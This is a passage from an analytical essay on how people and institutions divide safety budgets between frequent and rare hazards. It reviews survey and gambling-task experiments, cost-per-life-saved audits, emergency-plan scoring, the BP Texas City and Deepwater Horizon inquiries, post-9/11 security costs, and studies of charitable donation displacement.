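Friedman also asked respondents which hazards could do the most harm in a particularly disastrous year. Their answers had no statistically significant link with their priorities in his main analysis, but did in a more detailed analysis of individual answers. If people gave much extra weight to possible catastrophes, these answers should have predicted their priorities better.

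However, neither question about harm measures expected harm. Deaths in the past year are a poor guide to a hazard that strikes once a century, and the toll in a disastrous year doesn't reflect how often such years happen. Respondents could correctly rank nuclear war low for recent deaths and high for disaster potential without having any view on its expected harm. The survey therefore can't show how people would use expected harm if they knew it.

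It can't identify the best use of the next dollar either. Friedman asked separately which hazards should get more money in total and which should get an extra $1 billion, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.95. He takes this as evidence that people don't favour spending on small risks merely to keep them small. It may also mean that people answered both questions by judging each hazard's importance, even though a hazard that deserves a large total can be a poor use of the next billion.

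Friedman argues that disagreements over spending are mostly about values, so correcting people's factual beliefs would change little. He acknowledges that the survey shows only correlations, and that people may call a hazard unfair to justify spending they want for other reasons. A government might reasonably add fairness to its goal and give extra protection to people who had no say in the risk they faced, but it would still need to know how much protection each dollar buys.

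### How likely extinction would have to be

In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) examined views of the most extreme hazard, human extinction, in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. Asked directly, participants said the chance would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to be the very highest priority. They wanted society to devote far more resources to prevention, but saw it as one important issue among several.

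A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, or about four million a year over a century, even without counting future generations. But a threshold stated as a probability doesn't account for how much spending could reduce the risk. People can consistently want much more spending on a neglected danger without wanting it to be the top priority.

The 5% median isn't a reliable estimate of the danger. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that Americans in its earlier work gave a median of around 15% for extinction caused by AI alone by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Extinction from AI alone can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so either at least one of these medians is a poor measure of what Americans believe, or the two surveys reached very different people. A budget committee would do better to take its probabilities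 from another source.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities through reasoning and found them hard to shift. These judgments therefore seem more stable than answers to the disease problem, which changed with small differences in wording. They could still be wrong, since people can hold firmly to mistakes as well as to values.

### Dividing $100 million among three risks

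To identify mistakes in how people divide a budget, researchers need a task with a best answer. Elga and colleagues asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that protects humanity from extinction. Participants divided $100 million among three independent disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any would occur. They saw each disaster's probability and how much it would fall if they spent the whole budget on that disaster. The best division maximises the product of the chances of avoiding each disaster.

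Each participant worked through six of the problem's 120 versions. In total, 2,072 people passed the attention check, 783 in the first experiment and the rest in two later variants.

Participants divided the money too evenly. Elga and his colleagues measured evenness by *entropy*, which is zero when one risk gets all the money and about 1.10 when all three get equal amounts. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while the participants' averaged 1.03. A split of $66 million, $26 million and $8 million has an entropy of 0.83, and one of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million has 1.03.

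Part of this gap may come from averaging. The comparison seems to use the average allocation for each problem, which can be more even than any participant's choice. If half the participants gave everything to one risk and the other half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split.

The other finding doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from a formula fitted to individual choices. The formula gives each risk a score:

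*w* = 2.39 × (its share of total addressability) − 0.97 × (its share of total baseline survival)

Spending on each risk is then proportional to e^*w*. The two weights that would bring spending closest to the best allocations are 2.98 and 3.63. So participants gave about 80% of the ideal weight to how much money would help, but only 27% of the ideal weight to how likely people were to survive without it.

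Suppose the chances of surviving three disasters are 10%, 30% and 60%, and spending a whole $100 million budget on any one of them would raise that chance by 30 percentage points. The best division is about $83 million for the first, $17 million for the second and nothing for the third, which gives a 7.4% chance of surviving all three. The fitted formula predicts that people would spend about $41 million, $34 million and $25 million, which gives a 6.0% chance.

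The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%. If every risk were small, people would lose little by paying little attention to baseline survival. They would still lose something by spreading the money too evenly, unless returns diminished. Returns do diminish in most real programmes, so spreading money evenly may serve people better there than it did in the experiment.

Elga and his colleagues wondered whether people had struggled with the arithmetic. In two further versions, they described the effect of spending as an increase in the chance of avoiding each disaster. One of these also stated the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which people need to know to find the best strategy. Neither version helped, and the pattern of allocations stayed close to the original, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. The version that stated the factor seems to have confused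 people, as about 59% of its participants failed the attention check, compared with about 35% in the first experiment.

The researchers conclude that wording had almost no effect. One of their tests could not have detected an effect, because it compares the average allocation under different wordings, and the three allocations in every problem add up to the whole budget, so that average is always a third. The fitted weights suggest that wording made some difference. The weight on baseline survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 and 0.40. The correlation between people's allocations and the best ones also fell, from 0.74 to 0.52, so if anything, the new descriptions made people's choices worse.

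Elga and his colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which decision-makers compare complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of comparing projects one at a time. This should work for the problems in the experiment, since the best division would be the one labelled with the largest reduction in total risk. Experts would still have to estimate every probability to prepare the labels, and someone would have to choose which divisions to include. The researchers didn't test the idea, and they want to repeat the experiments with policymakers before making stronger recommendations.

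### Paying to survive a hundred rounds

The $100 million was hypothetical, but Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, had 157 people play 100 rounds for real money. In each round, players chose between a safe option that paid either nothing or 1p and a risky one that usually paid either nothing or 10p but had a 5% chance of "extinction", which ended all further earnings. After extinction, players kept what they had already earned in one version of the game but lost it in the other.

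When players keep their earnings, the best strategy depends on how much of the game is left. A risky choice pays 4.75p on average, 4.25p more than a safe one, but carries a 5% chance of losing all earnings from later rounds. It is therefore worth taking only if those rounds are worth less than 85p (4.25p/0.05), so a player should make 56 safe choices and then 44 risky ones.

People moved in the right direction but far too gradually. By round 50, about 47% of choices were risky, when all of them should still have been safe. Players who could lose their past earnings made only about 10% risky choices by then, and they stayed close to the best strategy throughout. Maier and colleagues had expected people to struggle with future earnings, because people often overlook what they would miss out on.

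*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a later game in which players could buy protection. The game had 100 rounds, each with an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%. Extinction wiped out a player's bonus and ended all further earnings, but every £0.02 a player spent halved the risk for that round.

The best amount to spend depends on what the player stands to lose. Suppose the player could lose £2 in past and future earnings and faces a 10% risk. The first 2p removes 5 percentage points of risk, which is worth 10p. The second 2p is worth 5p and the third 2.5p, but a fourth would be worth only 1.25p, less than it costs, so the player should stop at 6p. By the same reasoning, the player should spend 4p when the risk is 5% and 2p when it is 2.5%. The table compares this with spending 4p every time, which costs the same overall if the three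 risks are equally common.

| Risk in the round | Best spending | Risk left | Even spending | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2p | 1.25% | 4p | 0.625% |
| 5% | 4p | 1.25% | 4p | 1.25% |
| 10% | 6p | 1.25% | 4p | 2.5% |

The best strategy reduces every risk to the same level, because the next 2p then buys the same amount of safety in every round. If the stake stayed at £2 for 99 rounds, with 33 at each starting level of risk, a player would have a 29% chance of surviving every round with the best strategy and 23% with even spending.

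Like the even spender, real players spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, and failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on. They went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

The game is stronger evidence of a real error than the $100 million task, because players had their own money at stake and the best strategy calls for more spending on larger risks even when no single round is very dangerous. Players misallocated money even though they knew every probability and exactly what 2p would do. The game therefore can't show how a government should spend when it has to guess the probabilities and the effects of its spending.

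The small risks in the game are also much larger than those of rare disasters. A player who faced a 2.5% risk without protection in each of 100 rounds would have a 92% chance of going extinct, while the county's dam has about a 5% chance of a full collapse in 100 years. People who overspend on a 2.5% risk therefore may not overspend on the dam. Maier and colleagues cite research in which people who learn about a rare event from experience, rather than from a stated probability, tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. They also cite a review of natural hazards which found that personal experience strongly affects how people perceive a risk, while the likelihood of a disaster hardly does. Most county officials will have seen many crashes but never a dam collapse.

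## What spending audits and accident inquiries found

Real agencies and companies rarely know their risks, or what their money will buy, as well as the players in these games did. Auditors have tried to judge their spending by comparing the cost per life saved of different programmes. If each dollar went where it would save the most lives, the last dollar spent would save about as many lives in one programme as in another. Accident inquiries add evidence of what a company measured and paid for in the years before a disaster.

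### Cost per life saved

In *Value of a Life*, Graham and Vaupel (1981) used 35 studies of American health, safety and environmental programmes to compare 57 pairs of policies, such as optional versus mandatory air bags. For each pair, they took the extra cost of the change, subtracted any benefits other than fewer deaths, and divided the result by the number of extra lives saved.

Thirteen of the 57 changes had no net cost, because benefits such as fewer injuries covered their full cost. The most expensive per life saved was a tighter workplace limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, at $169 million.

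| Agency | Policy changes | Median cost per life saved | Changes costing over $3 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 6 | $50,000 | 0 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 29 | $64,000 | 0 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 5 | $102,000 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 10 | $2.6 million | 5 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | 7 | $12.1 million | 7 |

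All seven workplace policies dealt with chemicals. Going by the medians, a dollar spent on road safety saved nearly 200 times as many lives as a dollar spent on these policies.

Part of the gap reflects how far each policy went. Limiting acrylonitrile to 2 parts per million cost $3.5 million per life saved. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1 cost $28.8 million for each additional life, and lowering it again to 0.2 cost $169 million. Smoke detectors also had diminishing returns. Installing them in bedrooms cost $1,300 per year of life saved, while adding them to every other room cost $32,000. An agency can therefore look wasteful because its last step was expensive, even if its first step saved lives at a low cost.

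The underlying estimates were rough. Seven of them were for the same change, requiring air bags, and they ranged from $0 to $408,000 per life. A twofold difference between two programmes therefore means little, but such errors are less likely to explain a 200-fold difference between agencies.

People didn't need to agree on the value of a life to judge most of the policies. Graham and Vaupel considered values from $170,000 to $3 million reasonable at the time, and only 11 of the 57 policies had a cost per life saved within that range. The rest were either good value or poor value at any figure in it. Counting years of life instead of lives hardly changed the ranking, but it widened the gaps between policies because the average road crash victim loses 41 years of life and the average cancer victim loses 16.

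Graham and Vaupel accept that a society may choose to spend more to prevent deaths that are especially painful or that the victims did nothing to risk. Friedman's survey suggests that Americans want this, since unfairness predicted their spending priorities better than harm did. But giving an unfair death ten times the weight of another would still leave most of the 200-fold difference hard to defend.

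None of the 57 policies was aimed at a rare disaster. An audit of policies that were would be much less certain, because the number of lives saved depends on a probability that nobody can work out by counting past events. The extra work considered for the county would cost $20 million per life saved at the junctions and $50 million at the dam. If a full collapse is four times as likely as the engineers think, and the work removes the same share of the risk, the cost per life saved at the dam also falls to $20 million.

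### Sixty thousand lives a year

Tammy Tengs, Graham and colleagues at Harvard later assembled a much larger collection of estimates. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) gives the net cost per year of life saved for 587 measures. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, controlling chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

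In 1996 Tengs and Graham used 185 of these measures, those with national figures, to estimate how many years of life are lost to poor allocation. They multiplied each measure's cost and benefit by experts' estimates of the share of the target population it reached. Tengs describes the results in a 1997 report for the think tank NCPA. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 1.23 million. That plan would fund every measure that costs less than about $600,000 per year of life saved, and no others.

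The difference comes to about 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. That exceeds the $21.4 billion it was spending only because some of the neglected measures save more money than they cost.

Tengs also tested simpler rules on ten of the measures, with a budget of $210 million. Existing spending saved 7,645 years of life. Giving priority to the measures that reach the most people would save 8,999, and giving priority to the most cost-effective would save 9,325. In this small example, the crude rule of ranking measures by how many people they reach achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement, but it might do much worse on a list where costs varied differently.

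Graham called the loss of 60,000 lives "statistical murder", and politicians used the figure to argue against regulation. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Heinzerling (2002) found that the EPA had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the study's 185. Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 of all 185 measures as completely unimplemented. The study therefore treated at least 59 measures that had never taken effect as if someone were paying for them, when there was no spending on them to redirect.

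Tengs replied that the experts thought some companies had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling finds this implausible for measures that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved, and she is probably right. She also found duplicate entries, including five for controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. Two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass plants are $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. With such duplicates, an optimiser could appear to save money just by choosing one analyst's figure over another's.

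These errors weaken the case against regulators more than the claim that the country could spend its money better. The study's 139 government regulations accounted for $4.1 billion of the $21.4 billion, so most of the spending would remain even if all the regulatory spending was imaginary. Heinzerling herself points out that over half of the potential gain was in medicine, and that less than 2% could come from moving money around within the EPA. Relying on the figure of 60,200 would be unwise, and it gives little support to the idea that environmental rules were killing people on that scale.

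Heinzerling's objection to discounting matters more for rare disasters. Tengs and Graham discounted future years of life by 5% for each year of delay. At that rate, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today. If repairs to the county's dam saved 0.02 lives a year for a century, they would save two lives, but discounting reduces this to 0.4. Tengs defends discounting because, without it, a funder could always save more lives by investing the money and waiting. Heinzerling answers that some protection has to happen now or not at all. That is true of an ageing dam, but a funder with other uses for the money still needs a way to compare lives saved now with lives saved later.

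Later audits are narrower. In 1992, the White House budget office, OMB, ranked 50 regulations by cost per life saved, which ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to billions. It later published a table of ten rules from 1995 to 2000. The Life You Can Save's *How Much Are We Willing to Spend to Save a Life* cites another compilation of American regulations, by former OMB official John Morrall, that was last updated in 2003. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life* is more recent and reports very large differences in cost-effectiveness among health interventions, but it doesn't audit government safety spending.

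### The EPA's budget and its list of risks

The EPA also examined its own priorities in *Unfinished Business* (1987), for which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. Its Science Advisory Board followed with *Reducing Risk* in 1990. According to Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, the staff found that most of the agency's resources were not going to the risks they considered largest. Spending matched public opinion polls more closely. The staff ranked indoor radon, hazardous air pollutants, climate change and ozone depletion higher than the public did, and higher than they stood in the agency's priorities.

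The comparison shows that spending didn't follow the experts' judgement of risk, but this doesn't prove the money was badly spent. Hammitt argues that the agency should have ranked ways of reducing risk rather than the risks themselves, because the next dollar may do the most good when spent on a smaller risk.

A risk's rank also depends on how the analyst divides the list. Air pollution may rank high as one item, but if the list separates ozone, carbon monoxide and fine particles, some will rank high and others low. If the county has twenty equally dangerous junctions and lists each one separately, the dam looks twenty times as bad as any of them, though it is no worse than all twenty together. Hammitt recommends grouping actions that have similar returns, so that splitting an item doesn't change its rank.

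His method requires far more information, including the cost of each remedy and any new risks it creates, so he accepts a ranking of risks as a shortcut. A ranking can also help a government educate the public or reach a political agreement, but neither use determines where the government should spend its next dollar.

### Rare events in emergency plans

A ranking can't guide spending on rare disasters if its scale hardly accounts for them. Mamuji and Etkin (2019, *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*) reviewed plans from the 50 American states and from Canada's provinces and territories, along with nine national or regional risk registers. They checked which formula each used and the rarest category of event it recognised.

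In 21 of the 37 states that could be placed in a table, the rarest category was for events with a yearly probability above 1%, and in five of these it was above 10%. By contrast, the British, Swedish and Finnish registers had a category for events with a yearly probability between 0.001% and 0.01%. American federal guidance may have contributed to the difference, because it limited communities to threats that "could plausibly occur" but set no probability below which they could ignore an event.

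Kansas scored each hazard from 1 to 4 on four scales and combined the scores with weights of 45% for probability, 30% for severity, 15% for short warning and 10% for duration. Every hazard with up to a 1-in-10 yearly chance got the lowest probability score. Under this formula, a disaster with that probability score gets at most 2.65 overall, which is less than the 2.8 for a hazard that strikes every year with little warning but does negligible damage and ends quickly.

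Ohio used a matrix in which an event with little or no chance of happening within 100 years could never score above 2 out of 5. Mamuji and Etkin point out that a nuclear accident that destroyed the state would then rank below a common coastal flood.

They also call it a logical error to add probability and severity scores, as at least 18 states did. That claim is too broad, because adding works when every step on the scales multiplies the probability or severity by the same factor. The steps on Kansas's scales don't do this, and its formula also gives probability more weight than severity.

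Mamuji and Etkin also criticise plans that treat equal average losses as equal risks, which they call a *false equivalence*. A town can probably recover from losing 1% of its assets every year, but it may not recover from losing everything once a century.

The review covers governments' written plans, not their spending. A state may protect its dams well through a separate programme, whatever score its emergency office gives them. The scores are most likely to do harm where officials use them to decide which hazards should receive money or further study.

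### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Companies face a similar problem when they judge safety by counting injuries. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit after maintenance. A gauge gave a false reading and an alarm failed. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injured about 180 others.

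The refinery's rate of recorded injuries, the usual measure of safety, was low and falling. But this rate mostly reflects *personal safety*, such as preventing falls and cuts, rather than *process safety*, which means keeping flammable, toxic or pressurised material inside the equipment. The injury rate can therefore fall while a refinery's valves and alarms get worse.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found many signs of such a decline. The same vent system had released flammable vapour in at least eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. In most start-ups during the previous five years, liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. BP had ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999 and had asked for another 25%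 cut for 2005.

A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The incidents with the vent were precursors that happened often enough for managers to count.

Five years after Texas City, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The rig had gone seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day's work. On 20 April 2010, while visiting executives were on board praising that record, gas and oil burst out of the well. The explosions that followed killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days.

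Here too, the warnings came from well operations rather than injury figures. In March, the crew took about half an hour to notice that gas and fluid had entered the well. Four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew had narrowly avoided one in the North Sea, but the company didn't pass on the lesson effectively. On the day of the blowout, a test showed pressure in the drill pipe when there should have been none, and the crew accepted a mistaken explanation.

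Seven years without a lost-time accident was far too short a record to show that a blowout was unlikely. Transocean nevertheless called 2010 its best year ever for safety because its overall injury rate was low. It paid its executives safety bonuses, which they donated to the victims' families after public criticism.

These inquiries show that a site can have a good injury record while seriously neglecting a rare hazard. They can't show how often this happens, because refineries with few injuries and no explosions aren't investigated in this way. Investigators may also find warning signs more obvious than they were at the time, because they know how the accident ended. Hindsight is less of a concern for Texas City, where the refinery's own staff had put the warning in writing before the explosion.

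### Heinrich's triangle

Managers had a theory to justify relying on injury rates. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety trainers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In the 1960s another insurance researcher, Frank Bird, analysed about 1.75 million reported accidents and proposed a similar triangle, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury.

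If minor and major accidents have the same causes, a company can use the frequent minor ones to learn about the rare major ones. Heinrich's figures referred to accidents of the same kind, but many managers assumed that reducing minor injuries of any kind would reduce deaths in the same proportion.

A hypothetical factory with 100 minor injuries a year shows how this can go wrong. Ninety come from slips and cuts, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing someone. The other ten come from failures of pressurised equipment, each with a 1-in-100 chance. The factory can expect about 0.1 deaths a year, nearly all from the equipment. Halving slips and cuts would reduce recorded injuries by 45% but expected deaths by less than 0.5%.

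Some evidence supports a modest form of the triangle. In 2018 Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found in records from more than 25,000 American mining sites that those with a higher number of less severe injuries were more likely to have a death later. An inspector who knows nothing else about two mines therefore has some reason to visit the one with more injuries first. The finding doesn't prove that preventing the less severe injuries would prevent the deaths, since poor management might cause both.

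Linda Bellamy studied about 23,000 serious Dutch workplace accidents and concluded that smaller accidents can reveal the causes of larger ones if both involve the same hazard. The proportion of accidents that are fatal differs greatly between hazards, so no single accident triangle, with one ratio of minor to fatal accidents, fits a whole workplace. A company can learn something about its chance of a major leak from minor leaks, but very little from twisted ankles.

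National figures are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.7 in 2022. Over the same period, the rate of fatal injuries among all workers rose from 3.5 to 3.7 per 100,000. Changes in the mix of jobs may explain some of this, and companies can hide a sprain more easily than a death, so minor injuries may have fallen by less than a quarter. But if companies hide injuries to improve their figures, the injury rate is an even worse guide to spending.

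After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the oil industry for better ways to measure safety, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four levels. The top two count larger and smaller releases of dangerous material. The third counts occasions when a safety system had to act or equipment went outside its limits, and the fourth counts failures of routine work, such as overdue inspections. The standard keeps Heinrich's triangle but applies it to a single type of hazard, which is how the evidence suggests it should be used.

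### Aviation security after September 11

A disaster can also push spending too far toward preventing another like it. After terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, the government greatly increased security spending. *Risk and decision-making for extreme events* (Stewart, 2023) puts the annual budget for domestic homeland security at about $120 billion. Stewart, a civil engineer, cites an estimate he made with the political scientist John Mueller that American counter-terrorism costs between 5 and 75 times what its benefits are worth.

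Some of the spending may also have caused deaths. Delays at airports encouraged people to drive short distances instead of flying, which is much safer. Stewart cites an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year. The government valued a life at $7.5 million for such decisions, which makes this a loss of $3.75 billion a year. The estimate seems to rest on about 130 deaths attributed to baggage screening in the last three months of 2002, so it may overstate the effect in later years, once passengers had got used to the queues.

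Defenders of the spending can answer that a low death rate may be the result of security rather than a reason to cut it. Stewart puts an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at one in 4 million if 2001 is included and one in 39 million for the years since. We can't tell from either figure how many attacks would have happened with weaker defences. Terrorists, unlike floods and falling rocks, can also choose the least protected target.

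Visible security may also protect people on the roads. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died in road crashes in the year after the September 11 attacks because they avoided flying. If airport checks persuaded frightened passengers to fly again, the checks prevented some road deaths, even if they never stopped a terrorist.

These replies justify some measures better than others. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller compared two measures, assuming that without the new security an attack on the scale of 2001 would happen once every ten years and kill an average of 300 people a year. They estimated that stronger cockpit doors would prevent about a sixth of these deaths, or 50 a year, for $40 million, which is $800,000 per life saved. Armed air marshals would prevent about five a year for $900 million, or $180 million per life saved.

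Counting only deaths understates the benefits of both measures, because such an attack also does economic damage. Suppose this damage is $100 billion per attack. With lives valued at $7.5 million each, one attack then costs about $122 billion, or an average of $12.2 billion a year. The doors prevent about $2 billion of these losses a year, fifty times what they cost. The marshals prevent about $200 million, less than a quarter of their cost.

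To break even, the marshals would have to prevent about one attack in 14 instead of the assumed one in 60. A defender of the marshals might well believe that they do, since the chance of meeting one could deter people from trying. Attacks of this kind are too rare to show which rate is closer to the truth, but the doors are worth the money under either assumption about the marshals.

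## When spending on one hazard does not take from another

If the American government had disbanded its air marshals, Congress might have spent their $900 million a year on something unrelated to safety or left it with taxpayers. An audit of cost per life saved can show what moving money would achieve without showing that anyone is able to move it.

Arguments from marginal returns depend on four assumptions: the budget is fixed, people and money can switch from one hazard to the other, reducing one hazard leaves the other unchanged, and each extra dollar does less than the one before. If any of these is false, it may still be better to spend on the hazard with the lower marginal return.

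### How each assumption can fail

The total safety budget isn't fixed if donors care what their money is for. Suppose a family who lost relatives in a flood offers the county $1 million for its dam, and would otherwise keep the money. The county should accept, even though the same sum would save two and a half times as many lives if spent on road junctions, unless the dam work also needs something required for work on the junctions, such as the time of the county's only surveyor.

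Skills are harder to move than money. Suppose a county's dam engineer prevents 0.03 deaths a year, while a road engineer on the same salary prevents 0.05. The county would still lose by moving the dam engineer to roads, because she knows little about traffic and might prevent only 0.01 deaths a year there. If she dislikes the work, she may also leave for a dam job in another state. Over ten years the answer can change, because the county can hire a road engineer when she retires and students can choose what to study. Marginal returns are therefore a better guide to hiring and training than to assigning current staff.

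Some measures reduce both hazards. An ambulance station that costs $1 million a year might prevent 0.035 deaths from crashes and 0.018 from dam failures, or 0.053 in total. For the same money, repairing junctions prevents 0.05 deaths and repairing dams prevents 0.02. The station prevents the most deaths, but the road department and the dam office would both turn it down, because each counts only the deaths from its own hazard. Akbari and MacKenzie's Iowa study includes a real example, public safe rooms that protect people from both tornadoes and earthquakes. A funder has to add up a measure's effects on every hazard, including harmful ones. For example, keeping a reservoir low makes a dam failure less dangerous but leaves less water for fighting fires.

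Some projects, such as a spillway, protect nobody until they are finished, so their returns don't diminish from the start. Suppose the finished spillway costs $5 million a year to finance and would prevent 0.4 deaths a year. Spending the same money at the junctions would prevent at most 0.25 deaths a year, and probably fewer because returns there fall, so the spillway is better. But a county that moved its money $1 million at a time would never begin the spillway, because the first million would prevent no deaths.

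When several funders share the cost, the value of one contribution depends on what the others give. If the other funders have already promised $4 million, the county's $1 million completes the spillway and prevents all 0.4 deaths a year, but if they pay nothing, its money is wasted. Contributing is better than repairing junctions if the chance that the others pay is above one in eight (0.05/0.4). The county can avoid this risk by promising its share only if the rest arrives. Funders should also be careful about claiming credit. If five of them give $1 million each, each can truthfully say that the spillway would not exist without its gift, but their claims add up to 2 deaths prevented a year when the spillway prevents only 0.4.

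### A rule for money that attracts more money

Many funders have a partly fixed budget. Suppose a charity moves one dollar from a frequent hazard to a rare one, and the move attracts *m* new dollars from donors who care about the rare hazard. It then spends a share *s* of the new money on the frequent hazard, perhaps because part of every gift supports its older programmes.

The frequent hazard loses a dollar and gets back *sm*, so its net loss is 1 − *sm*. The rare hazard gains the dollar and the rest of the new money, or 1 + (1 − *s*)*m*. If the marginal returns are F for the frequent hazard and R for the rare one, the move reduces expected harm when

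R × (1 + (1 − *s*)*m*) > F × (1 − *sm*).

As long as the rare hazard does gain money, this is the same as

R/F > (1 − *sm*) / (1 + (1 − *s*)*m*).

When *m* is zero, the right-hand side is 1 and the charity should compare the two returns as usual. A negative *m* means the move drives donors away. The table assumes that spending on the frequent hazard rises or falls by 40% of any gain or loss in donations.

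| New money per dollar moved | Rare hazard gains | Frequent hazard loses | Rare hazard's return must exceed this share of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$0.50 | $0.70 | $1.20 | 171% |
| $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 100% |
| $0.50 | $1.30 | $0.80 | 62% |
| $1.00 | $1.60 | $0.60 | 38% |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $0 | 0% |

The threshold in the last column is the frequent hazard's loss divided by the rare hazard's gain, which is the displacement for each dollar the rare hazard ends up with. In the earlier state dam fund case, the junctions lost $200,000 for $1 million of dam work, so the threshold is 20%. The dam work passes the test because its return is 40% of the junctions' return.

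The rule can change how a funder divides a budget. In the earlier example with $10 million, the best division gave $4.4 million to the rare hazard. Suppose each dollar for that hazard now attracts 50 cents in new donations, 40% of which goes to the frequent hazard. The funder should then give the rare hazard $6.2 million of its own money. With the donations, the rare hazard gets $8.0 million and the frequent one $5.1 million, which leaves 8.1 deaths a year instead of 9.7. The old division would also have attracted donations and left 8.4 deaths, so most of the gain comes from the donations. If each dollar drove away 50 cents instead, the funder should give the rare hazard only $2.5 million.

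But donors have to take the new money from some other use. Suppose they take all of it from a malaria charity that does as much good per dollar as work on the frequent hazard. At *m* = 0.5, the move then takes 80 cents from work on the frequent hazard and 50 cents from work on malaria, and adds $1.30 to work on the rare hazard. The threshold returns to 100%, as in the ordinary comparison. If donors take half from the malaria charity and half from their holiday savings, the threshold is 81%.

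Spending on the frequent hazard may also attract money. If every dollar the county spends on junctions brings a federal grant of 50 cents, moving a dollar away also loses the grant. The junctions' loss rises from 80 cents to $1.30, and the threshold is again 100%. A charity that wants to work on dramatic disasters may count the donors it would gain but overlook those it would lose.

A director who spends an hour on the dam can't spend that hour on the junctions, however much the dam's supporters donate. A charity can hire more people with more money, but each person must still choose the best use of their time.

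### What donors do after a disaster

Economists have measured displacement most directly among charities. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) used 327 deadly tornadoes that struck the United States between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes suit this purpose because nobody can predict them and each one damages a small area. The researchers combined the tornadoes' paths with tax records for about 27,000 postal areas. These records include about 84% of individual giving, whichever charity receives it.

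For each additional tornado death, people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2.21 million more to charity that year. The standard error is $1.09 million, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to more than $4 million. Donors increased their total giving rather than only dividing a fixed amount differently, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

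Total giving can rise even when some gifts are displaced. If people gave $3 million to tornado victims and cut their other gifts by $0.8 million, the total would also rise by $2.2 million. Deryugina and Marx therefore examined the charities' accounts. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado received about $740,000 more per death, with a standard error of $423,000. Charities farther away in the same state, close to the donors, showed no significant change.

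In another version of the paper, Deryugina and Marx could statistically rule out that more than 16 cents of each dollar given to tornado relief came at the expense of the donors' local charities. Even at 16 cents, tornado relief would justify the loss if a dollar of it did about a sixth as much good as a dollar given to a local charity. Deryugina and Marx couldn't test whether charities in other states lost money, and their records leave out most poorer households, which may be less able to give more.

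*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) tracks donations in Britain day by day, using records from more than 100,000 people who held Charities Aid Foundation accounts, which work like bank accounts for giving. Between 2009 and 2014, these people made 4.5 million donations to over 80,000 charities. In that period, the Disasters Emergency Committee, an alliance of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

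| Period after an appeal | Donations to the alliance and its members | Donations to all other charities |
|---|---|---|
| First five weeks | 381% higher | 10% higher |
| Whole twenty weeks | 71% higher | About the same |

Other charities gained at first and then received less than usual for several weeks, apparently because donors had made some of their gifts early. The appeals would have seemed to help every charity in data from only the first five weeks, and to hurt the others in data from only the next five. Over the full twenty weeks, total donations rose by almost 7%.

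If all the money for disasters had come from other charities, their donations would have fallen by about 4.5%. The estimated fall was 0.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, it would mean that roughly 18% of the disaster money came from other charities. But donations to health charities fell by 5%, so a hospital charity could have good reason to complain about disaster appeals even though charities as a whole showed no clear loss.

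One possible weakness is that money in these accounts can go only to charity, so donors might have emptied them faster for an appeal and had less to give later. Scharf and colleagues looked beyond the twentieth week and found no significant change, which makes this less likely. But just over half of the account holders were among the most generous tenth of British donors, so the results may not hold for people who give less.

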